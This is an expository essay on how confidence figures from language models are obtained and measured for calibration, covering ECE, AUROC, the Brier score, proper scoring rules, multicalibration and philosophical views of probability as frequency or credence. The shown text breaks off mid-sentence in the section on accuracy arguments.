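# Calibration of model-reported probabilities and what they do and do not tell us about truth

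## What a model's confidence figure is and how calibration is measured

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, after training on a very large body of writing. When asked a question, it can return an answer along with a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is right. Such numbers are calibrated if they match the frequency of correct answers, so that about 80% of the answers given 0.8 are right. This matters when someone has to act on answers without checking them all. A hospital could use answers at 0.99 without review and send answers at 0.6 to a doctor, but only if the numbers are calibrated. Weather forecasters had the same problem with the probability of rain, and one of the main measuring tools, the Brier score, comes from them.

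There are at least four common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model, and they can give widely different figures for the same answer.

### One question, four figures

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "Who was the third president of the United States?" Suppose a model correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson".

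The model wrote that name in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the values are positive and add up to 1. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

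A setting called the temperature changes how concentrated the probabilities are without changing the order of the tokens. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the three-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.51. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, and that all tokens approach equal probability as the temperature becomes very high.

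An answer's token probability is calculated from the probabilities the network gives each of its tokens. If the network gives "Thomas" 0.5 and then, after "Thomas", gives "Jefferson" 0.98, the product, 0.49, is the probability that the model writes "Thomas Jefferson" at this point. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is 0.70.

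Neither number is quite the probability that Jefferson was the third president. "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson" are the same answer, but the network divides its probability among them. Kadavath and colleagues avoid this by listing lettered options, so that each possible answer is a single token. The text before the answer also has a large effect. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, for five freely downloadable models on four sets of questions. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The wording of the instruction accounted for most of the change in how this score compared with the models' stated confidence. A chat model that sees only a question probably tends to reply in a full sentence,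 which leaves little probability for a bare name.

Another method, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), has the model check a proposed answer. They put the question and the answer back into a prompt, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and look at the probability the model assigns to each letter. If "A" gets 0.60 and "B" gets 0.15, with the rest scattered over other tokens, researchers usually divide 0.60 by the sum of the two, 0.75, and report 0.80. Because the model is judging whether the answer is true, the probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer. In their tests, P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 0.5 for typical answers when the prompt contained no solved examples. Adding solved examples improved the calibration.

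To measure sampled agreement, someone asks the model the same question repeatedly, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates each group's share of the total. This method doesn't use the network's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues list five sampled answers to a question about the third US president: James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington, and Thomas Jefferson twice. Two of the five answers are Jefferson, so his sampled agreement is 0.4. The figure depends on the temperature. At a temperature of zero, every answer is the same, so agreement is 1 whether the model is right or wrong.

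In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) separate the randomness of picking tokens from uncertainty about the world, and observe that agreement among sampled answers measures uncertainty only if the two coincide. They don't always coincide. For example, a model asked for any composite number below 100 may give a different answer each time even if it never makes a mistake.

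Stated confidence is the simplest kind to get, because one only has to ask the model for it. Kim and Kang prompted for a best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is right. The model might write "Thomas Jefferson" and "0.95". This works with any commercial chatbot, including those whose makers do not disclose token probabilities. But the digits are tokens like any others, so "0.95" need not match the probability the network gave to "Thomas Jefferson". The stated figures also tend to cluster at high values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three models on a set of mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of replies gave a figure below 0.5, and that wrong answers also had high figures.

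Models sometimes give no readable confidence figure, and how researchers handle the missing figures affects the result. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a model gave readable stated confidence on only 3 of 50 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted an unreadable reply or a refusal as a random guess at 25% in *Confidence Bench*, where each question had four options. They argue that dropping those replies would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they should.

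The answer "Thomas Jefferson" has now been given confidence figures of 0.49, 0.70, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.95. All but the 0.40 are made up, but a spread this large is realistic. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability on the same questions. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which confidence figure and which prompt were used.

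### Calibration and its error

Whichever figure one picks, the definition of calibration is the same. Guo and colleagues write it as a condition on every possible value p between 0 and 1:

Pr(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

No finite test can check calibration exactly, because few answers will share a confidence value such as 0.8137. Researchers therefore group answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of its answers that are right.

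An invented example shows what this measure detects and what it misses. Three models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Model C has the same two groups of right and wrong answers, but gives 0.95 to the first group and 0.6 to the second.

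A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with average confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Model A has one point, at (0.6, 0.6), and Model B has two, at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9), all on the diagonal. Model C's points, at (0.6, 0.3) and (0.95, 0.9), fall below it, so Model C is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a few questions.

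Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Models A and B have an ECE of 0. For Model C it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the signed gap. If Model B swapped its two confidence figures, giving 0.3 to its good answers and 0.9 to its bad ones, the signed gap would be zero but the ECE would rise to 0.6.

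ECE depends on where the bins fall. Suppose a model gives 0.61 to the group with 45 right answers and 0.69 to the group with 15. With ten bins of equal width, both figures fall between 0.6 and 0.7. The average confidence in that bin is 0.65 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE is only 0.05. With bins half as wide, it is 0.34. There is no standard choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten with equal numbers of answers. The choice may matter less in practice than this example suggests. When Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probability, switching ECE estimators changed the gap between the two by 0.005 to 0.027 on average, whereas changing the text before the answer changed it by 0.287.

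Calibration also depends on which questions are asked, and this dependence is harder to avoid. Suppose the 50 answers to which Model B gives 0.9 are half history and half chemistry, with all 25 history answers right and 20 of the 25 chemistry answers right. The figure is calibrated for the 50 together, but too low for history and too high for chemistry. Matta and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the set contains only questions that the model got wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high. A good result on a benchmark therefore carries over to a hospital only as far as the questions there resemble the benchmark's.

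### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Model A is perfectly calibrated but almost useless, because its constant 0.6 reflects only its overall accuracy and doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Matta et al. and Wang et al. both use this constant forecaster as their standard warning against relying on ECE alone. The example is realistic, since anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can build such a forecaster.

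Model A lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence figure to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Every pair from model A is a tie, so A scores 0.5. Model B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher figure in 1,575 of them, the wrong answer does in 75, and 750 are ties, so B scores about 0.81. Model C gets the same score because AUROC depends only on the order of the figures, and C orders its answers just as B does.

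Published AUROC comparisons conflict on which of the four kinds of figure is the best guide to whether an answer is correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. Matta and colleagues found the reverse on 1,500 factual questions: agreement among 16 samples scored 0.825, P(True) 0.596 and stated confidence 0.559. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found agreement slightly ahead on one measure and stated confidence ahead on another, but it used only 50 questions and had wide margins of error.

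Part of the conflict probably comes from the set-ups. Three extra samples allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties, and Meyer and colleagues' two models made only nine and eight errors, so a few questions could shift the scores substantially. Regardless of the ranking, the extra samples unanimously supported four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A model that has absorbed a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, so resampling will not expose it.

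### The Brier score

Reporting ECE and AUROC together covers both qualities. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines the two qualities in a single number. If c is the confidence in an answer and z is the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), the score is the average of (c − z)² over all answers, and lower is better. Each of Model A's 60 right answers contributes 0.16 and each of its 40 wrong answers contributes 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Model B scores 0.15 and Model C about 0.196.

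Why square the difference, when the plain distance between c and z would be simpler? Suppose a forecaster thinks an answer has probability p of being right and reports q. The score the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not involve q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q equals p, so any other report makes the expected score worse. Scoring by plain distance would instead train people or models to exaggerate. The expected penalty would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 should report 1, which gives an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for reporting 0.7.

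A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they hold. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats scores as losses to minimise. ECE is not strictly proper, because a model able to produce B's figures would do no worse on ECE by reporting 0.6 throughout. Strict propriety determines what a forecaster who holds a probability should report, but it doesn't show whether a language model holds one.

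The leftover term, p(1 − p), is the price of uncertainty that even an honest forecaster pays. For blind guesses among four options it is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the baseline against which ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare their models. Over a whole test something similar happens, and when all the answers in a bin carry the same figure, the Brier score splits exactly:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

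The calibration term is the average squared gap between a bin's confidence and its accuracy, so it is like ECE but with the gaps squared. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it grows as the bins differ more in accuracy. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models.

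| Model | Confidence on the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.95 and 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.81 | 0.046 | 0.09 | 0.196 |

Model C is miscalibrated but still has a better Brier score than Model A, which has no calibration error. The better score reflects a practical advantage. Suppose a user acts on an answer whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, set by how harmful a mistake would be. If the threshold is below 0.6, the user acts on every answer from either model. If it is between 0.6 and 0.9, the user acts on none of Model A's answers but on 50 of Model C's, and gains by doing so because 90% of them are right. Model C does harm only when the threshold is between 0.9 and 0.95, because the user then acts on those same answers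 even though they are right less often than the threshold requires. The Brier score in effect averages over all these thresholds with equal weight, so it favors Model C even though a user with a threshold of 0.93 would be right to prefer Model A.

Model C is also easy to correct. Someone who has seen enough of its record can read 0.95 as 0.9 and 0.6 as 0.3, which makes its figures the same as Model B's. Relabelling doesn't help with Model A, because it always gives the same figure.

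Neither the Brier score nor ECE allows fair comparisons between models of different accuracy. Two models that assign 1.0 to every answer report confidence identically, but if one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, the first has an ECE and Brier score of 0.4, and the second has 0.1 for both. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this effect in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* and show it in real models. Across 40 comparisons, the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the better its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67). One of their remedies is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. After such corrections, the model that had looked better calibrated often came out worse. The link between accuracy and ECE should weaken when models are not overconfident, which may be why Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable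 correlation between the two across tasks in a large multiple-choice benchmark.

### Three meanings of "probability"

All these measures compare a figure with a count of right answers, but none of them establishes what the figure represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates degrees of confidence from physical probabilities, such as a radium atom's probability of decaying, and treats frequency as one account of the physical kind. For language models, it helps to consider frequency separately. The 0.95 on "Thomas Jefferson" might be a frequency, the share of right answers among all those given 0.95, or a credence, a degree of belief in this one proposition. Physical chance affects which token the program picks next, but not who was president in 1801. These meanings lead to three views of the figure. Some authors treat it as a forecast,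 to be judged by its record. Others treat it as a degree of belief, which must also obey the laws of probability. Still others hold that the only real probabilities here are the chances of one token following another, so "0.95" is a piece of text with no belief behind it.

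## The view that a probability is judged by its track record

People who treat a model's confidence figure as a forecast want to judge it as meteorologists judge a 70% chance of rain. Tomorrow's weather cannot refute that forecast, because 70% allows for both rain and sun. But anyone with records of a few hundred days with the same forecast can check whether it rained on about 70% of them. On this view, a forecast should be judged only by such counts, whatever the forecaster believes.

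### Scores that ignore the forecaster

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted weather forecasters to play the system instead of saying what they expected. His squared score was meant to remove that temptation. His example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the days. They score 0.095 on the scale now usual, where lower is better (Brier counted rain and no rain separately, which doubles every score). A forecaster who said 0.3 every day would have scored 0.21. The calculation uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, regardless of how the forecaster arrived at the probabilities.

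This view has a big advantage for language models because it doesn't require them to have beliefs, and people disagree about whether they do. It also doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a given day. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) thinks it is usually better to treat a forecast as an estimate of the event itself, which will turn out to be 0 (no rain) or 1 (rain).

Forecasts that don't match the observed frequencies can still be useful. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that the probabilities and the frequencies were related but not equal, and he advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. Dawid similarly says that if it rains on 20% of the days given a 30% chance, a user can read 30% as 20%. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that if a user replaces each figure with the frequency observed among the cases that received it, the calibration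 term of the Brier score falls to zero and the rest of the score doesn't change. No other relabelling of the same groups scores better on that record, under any proper scoring rule.

A model's raw score need not be a probability. If it rates its answers from 1 to 10, and 62% of the answers rated 7 have been right, a program can display 0.62 whenever the model writes 7. This method requires only a score that ranks answers well, and enough past answers to estimate how often answers with each score are right.

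When there are few past answers, it is safer to adjust a single number. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks, adjusts only the temperature, setting it to the value that best fits a set of questions with known answers. When there are two options, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1) and 0.99 becomes about 0.91. The ranking of the answers by confidence stays the same.

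Suppose a user treats each forecast as the true probability and takes the best action on that basis. Foster and Hart also prove that, if the forecasts are calibrated, no other fixed rule for turning forecasts into actions would have served the user better over the long run. This holds for any bounded gains and losses. A hospital that reviews every answer below 0.99 and a student who accepts anything above 0.5 can therefore rely on the same forecasts.

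### A reason to obey the laws of probability

In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) gives a reason to require that a forecaster's probabilities be consistent with one another, even if only outcomes count in judging them. He distinguishes whether later events vindicate an opinion from whether it was reasonable when the person expressed it. An opinion is unreasonable, he argues, if nothing that could happen would vindicate it. Philosophers who treat probabilities as degrees of belief had already argued this way about bets that are certain to lose. Van Fraassen uses calibration, rather than winning bets, as the measure of vindication.

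Suppose a forecaster gives 0.2 to "rain all day", 0.3 to "dry all day" and 0.6 to "one or the other". On any set of days, the frequency of "one or the other" is the sum of the other two frequencies, so the gaps between the three figures and their frequencies must add up to at least 0.1. Given the first two figures, all three can match their frequencies only if the third is 0.5. Van Fraassen proves the general result that a set of judgments can come as close to calibration as one likes, in some possible course of events with enough similar cases, if and only if it obeys the laws of probability.

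The requirement is deliberately weak. A forecaster who gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.99 every day satisfies it, because one can imagine a Sahara where it rains that often. Van Fraassen accepts this, writing that "Rationality is only bridled irrationality." His argument rules out some sets of probabilities, but we can tell which of the rest are good only by checking them against an actual record.

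### What Dawid proved

Dawid asked what forecasters should expect of their own records. Imagine a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing everything that has happened so far, including how earlier forecasts turned out. Someone else picks out days for a test, by any rule that uses only information available before the weather arrives. Let π be the average forecast on the selected days and p the fraction of them on which it rained. Dawid's theorem is that the forecaster must give probability 1 to

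p − π → 0

as the number of selected days grows without limit. If the rule selects days with a forecast close to 0.3, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain on them will settle close to 0.3.

The proof uses the fact that, under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected difference between outcome and forecast is zero each day, whatever happened before. The differences therefore behave like winnings from a series of fair bets, and the average winnings per bet shrink to zero.

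The certainty is the forecaster's own, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will be calibrated. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. This person is coherent and expects a perfect record, but will soon be wrong.

Dawid thought the theorem damaging to the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives a temperature each day that has, in the forecaster's view, a 50% chance of being exceeded, and it is exceeded on 80% of days. The forecaster should suspect that the forecasts are off, but a coherent forecaster must treat the run as a fluke and would be incoherent to recalibrate. Dawid adds that this dilemma is harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people use it tentatively and change or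 discard it when its predictions fail. A language model is such a system, so its users can recalibrate its probabilities without worrying whether the model could coherently do so itself. This is one reason to judge its probabilities by their track record.

The theorem also assumes feedback, and a deployed chatbot usually doesn't learn whether its earlier answers were right. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed what happens without feedback. A coherent forecaster that regards events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if it also regards them as independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 100 answers from a textbook are either all right or all wrong, with an even chance of each. It should give each answer a probability of 0.5, but it should expect the fraction of right answers to be 0 or 1. Answers from one language model share training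 data and misconceptions, so their independence is also doubtful.

### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed that for every such forecaster, some possible pattern of weather leaves the forecasts miscalibrated. In a simple version of the idea, an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, so forecasts below 0.5 are always too low and the rest are always too high.

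Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found that a forecaster that chooses its probabilities partly at random can bring them as close as it likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence of events. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual setting, in which the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except the random draws.

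*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. The forecaster may announce only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. It tries to keep the calibration error low, and an opponent tries to raise it. Suppose first that the opponent must reveal its strategy in advance, including any probabilities it uses. The forecaster can then work out the next day's probability of rain and announce the nearest allowed figure, which keeps the expected error below about 1/k if there are enough days.

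The next step uses the minimax theorem from game theory. In a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise, neither side does worse by committing to its strategy first. So the forecaster, without knowing the opponent's strategy, can adopt one that keeps the expected error just as low against any weather.

Such a forecaster could be calibrated about rain in Denver without knowing any meteorology. Foster and Vohra conclude that calibration can't distinguish it from a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Their survey also reports a broader theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. It shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that produces a result after a finite number of forecasts and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities.

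This weakens the evidence on language models less than it may seem to. The ignorant strategy depends on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast, and on correcting errors over a long run. A model with fixed weights cannot do that on a test if it isn't shown the results. If its probabilities are calibrated anyway, the cause came before the test. That cause may have been only information about the model's overall accuracy, which is enough to calibrate a forecaster that gives the same probability every time.

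### Asking for informative forecasts

One reply is to demand forecasts that are informative as well as calibrated. In their survey, Foster and Vohra consider a place where it rains every second day. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated there, but anyone planning a picnic would prefer a slightly miscalibrated forecast of 0.1 on dry days and 0.9 on rainy ones. That forecast also has a far better Brier score (0.01 against 0.25). Brier had already written in 1950 that a good match with the frequencies doesn't show how useful forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally close to 0 or 1.

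A good score alone still can't show that a forecaster is informed, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are, which nobody knows beforehand. Scores are better for comparing forecasters. The survey cites a result by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters is informed, provided that one of them is. Such comparisons are easy with language models because one can ask each model the same questions.

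### One answer in several groups

Even an informative forecaster's probabilities can match the results for one group of answers but not for another that overlaps with it. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied confidence figures for answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model, that a program had already corrected topic by topic. Among computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. Of these answers, 50.0% were right when the reasoning that the model wrote beforehand included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it did not.

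One of the hesitant answers has a reported probability of about 0.76, and one could defend either 75% or 50% as its chance of being right. Choosing the narrower group doesn't always settle the question. For example, the answer might also be in Portuguese, and 85% of the model's Portuguese answers at this confidence might have been right (an invented number). Neither the Portuguese answers nor the hesitant security answers contain the other group, and there may be no earlier answers that belong to both. Narrowing the group to answers exactly like this one doesn't help, because that group has a single member, and its accuracy is either 0 or 1.

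This is the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 people paid. Alfred, who was there, is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. Of everyone there, 99% failed to pay, compared with one of the ten Boy Scouts and one of the three Canadians. The probability that Alfred didn't pay could therefore be 0.99, 0.10 or 0.33, depending on which group's record is used. He is the only Canadian Boy Scout, so there is no record of others who are both.

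### Calibration within many groups at once

A user can require probabilities to match the observed frequencies in many groups, instead of choosing just one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced this requirement, called multicalibration. In its example, an outcome is certain for half of a population and impossible for the other half. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is calibrated over the whole population, but if anyone could have told the halves apart in advance, the forecaster is treating very different people alike.

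For language models, the condition is that for every group g in a chosen collection, and for every figure p,

Pr(answer is correct | confidence = p and the answer is in g) = p

The groups may overlap. Fedorova and colleagues use an approximate version. For each group, the average squared gap between reported probability and observed frequency must be at most a small tolerance, α, divided by the group's share of all answers, so smaller groups get more leeway.

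Their basic procedure starts from existing figures and finds the combination of group and figure with the largest error, taking into account how many answers the combination covers. It replaces the figure there with the observed frequency, and repeats until no large errors remain. Each replacement lowers the Brier score by the squared gap between the old figure and the observed frequency, times the share of answers affected. The score can't fall below zero, so the process must stop. For the security answers above, using 0.50 for the hesitant ones and 0.906 for the rest would cut their Brier score from about 0.19 to 0.15. On four sets of questions, adding groups based on the model's written reasoning to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on fresh answers by 4.5% to 15.0%.

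Multicalibration settles the case of the hesitant Portuguese answer only if someone thought of that group and had enough answers to measure it. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) objects that the method can overlook groups nobody chose. Roth and Tolbert have a partial answer. Suppose two models are calibrated on average in every group that anyone has checked, yet they often disagree. The cases where one model's figure is well above the other's form a new group, as do the cases where it is well below. In the larger of these groups, the models' average figures differ, so at least one model must be wrong, and correcting it lowers its Brier score. They estimate that about 34,000 cases would bring two fairly accurate models within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases. This method can reduce disagreement across many predictions, but no amount of such data determines the probability for Alfred.

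Multicalibration doesn't entirely exclude the ignorant forecaster either. Foster and Vohra's survey reports that, whatever the sequence of outcomes, a randomising forecaster can be calibrated within each group in any countable collection of groups defined by past outcomes and current forecasts. But if it rains every second day, a forecaster that is calibrated on odd and even days separately has to end up giving figures close to 0 and 1. It started out ignorant, but by then it has learned the pattern. How much knowledge multicalibration demonstrates therefore depends on how much of the pattern the groups capture.

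### Groups picked by the outcome

Matta and colleagues describe an extreme case, a set of only the questions that the model got wrong. Miscalibration on this set is no objection to the model's probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, and gives heads 0.5 on every toss, is miscalibrated on the tosses that landed tails. Any forecaster who is less than certain is likewise miscalibrated on the answers that were wrong. Dawid's theorem excludes such sets by requiring that the choice of test cases not depend on the outcome. He notes that one could otherwise force the frequency to zero.

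Matta and colleagues' complaint about topics is valid because a user can sort questions by topic before anyone checks the answers. The same is true of hesitation in the model's written reasoning. In practice, the selection can be harder to spot. A collection of chatbot mistakes that users posted online provides almost no evidence about calibration, however confident the chatbot was. If a benchmark's makers dropped every question that certain models answered correctly, those models will look overconfident on it because the questions were selected using their errors. That selection is a weaker explanation if a new model also looks overconfident.

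### From a record to one new answer

Suppose a model has given a probability of 0.8 to 100 answers, of which 80 were right, and now gives 0.8 to another. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any single event. The record indeed contains no fact about the new answer. But a user deciding whether to accept it will probably face many more like it, and the record is good evidence of what would happen if the user accepted them all.

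Applying a track record to a new question assumes that the new question is similar to the old ones. Van Fraassen proves that a forecaster who classifies days correctly and knows the true frequency of rain in each class will be perfectly calibrated, but his proof explicitly assumes that the days presented are representative of days in general. For a language model, the new question must come from the same mix of questions as the old ones, and the user must not already know something about it that places it in a group where the model has different accuracy at the same confidence.

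The mix of questions often changes. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight families of models in more than 100 languages and found that models such as Llama 3 were calibrated only in English. A record built on English questions would mislead someone asking in another language. A record also applies only to one version of a model, one prompt and one way of obtaining the probability. The record cannot show that the next question resembles the earlier ones, so the user needs some other reason to think so.

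Even with similar questions, the record is a limited sample. With 80 right out of 100, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. If only 16 of those answers were on the new question's topic, the margin for that topic would be about 20 points. Groups that resemble the new case more closely are usually smaller, so their accuracy is known less precisely. A doctor with no further information can reasonably treat the new answer as having an 80% chance of being right. If the doctor sees that the model switched between two diagnoses, and knows that such answers are right only half the time at that confidence, 50% is the better estimate.

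## The view that a probability is a degree of belief

The doctor's 50% concerns a single answer, which is already either right or wrong. Subjectivists hold that the figure measures the doctor's own uncertainty about that answer. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out this view in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed his own version in the 1930s. Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. In the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, de Finetti wrote that probability does not exist, and he compared belief in objective probabilities to belief in witches. He meant that probability exists only in people's minds.

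### Credence, truth and chance

Suppose a student reads in a reliable reference book that two countries signed a treaty in 1748, and gives the claim a credence of 0.9. The year is a misprint for 1784, so her credence is inaccurate, with a squared error of 0.81. It was still reasonable, because such books are rarely wrong. A second student has read nothing about the treaty and gives 1784 a credence of 0.9 because he likes the number. His credence is unreasonable, even though its squared error is only 0.01.

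Chance differs from both truth and credence. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses Amy, who wonders whether her package has arrived. The delivery either happened or it didn't, so its chance is now 0 or 1. Amy knows this, but her credence that the package has arrived can still be 0.5. Most factual questions people ask a language model, such as who the third president was, are also about things that are already settled.

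One objection to treating probabilities as people's opinions is that any number would then be as good as any other. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes Dawid and the philosopher Maria Carla Galavotti, who found that researchers in many fields suspect subjectivism of being an "anything goes" approach. Subjectivists reply first that credences must be coherent, and they have two main arguments for this.

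### The betting argument

An agent might have a credence of 0.6 in some claim A and also 0.6 in its negation, not-A, although the laws of probability require the two to add up to 1. If the agent treats its credences as fair prices, it will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if A is true, and the same for a ticket on not-A. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent pays 1.20, gets back 1, and loses 0.20 whether or not A is true.

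With credences of 0.4 and 0.4, the agent would lose by selling instead, since it would receive 0.80 for the two tickets and pay out 1. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are safe because, at those prices, any combination of tickets that loses money if A is true makes money if A is false, and vice versa.

De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage also devised a version without tickets, which Joyce (1998) describes in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. A player receives a dollar, announces a number for each claim, and pays back the average squared difference between those numbers and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Announcing 0.6 for both A and not-A costs 26 cents whether or not A is true, while announcing 0.5 for both costs 25 cents. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of numbers, some coherent set costs less in every possible case.

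People often read de Finetti as defining a credence as whatever number someone would announce in such a game. Joyce compares this to defining temperature as whatever thermometers measure. With that definition, nobody could know in advance that the readings track anything important, or that different thermometers would agree. We need an argument that the announced numbers reveal the person's credences, and the available argument assumes that the player maximises expected winnings.

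The standard objection, made by Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara in 1979, is that losing money has nothing to do with whether beliefs are true. Brian Skyrms replies that the lost money only illustrates a deeper inconsistency. The two tickets together guarantee a payment of 1, so the agent values the same thing at 1 under one description and at 1.20 under another. Joyce agrees that this is the best reading of the argument, but he points out that the inconsistency is in what the agent values, which leaves it unclear what is wrong with the beliefs themselves. The problem is worse for a language model, which has no money to lose and may not value anything.

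### The accuracy argument

Joyce's own argument treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, without relying on money or preferences. He takes the distinction between guesses and estimates from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in ten at-bats is either right or wrong, but an estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number. So 3.27 can be a good estimate even though nobody can get 3.27 hits. Similarly, a credence of 0.6 never equals the truth value, but it can be closer to it or further away.

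The agent with 0.6 in both claims has a total squared error of

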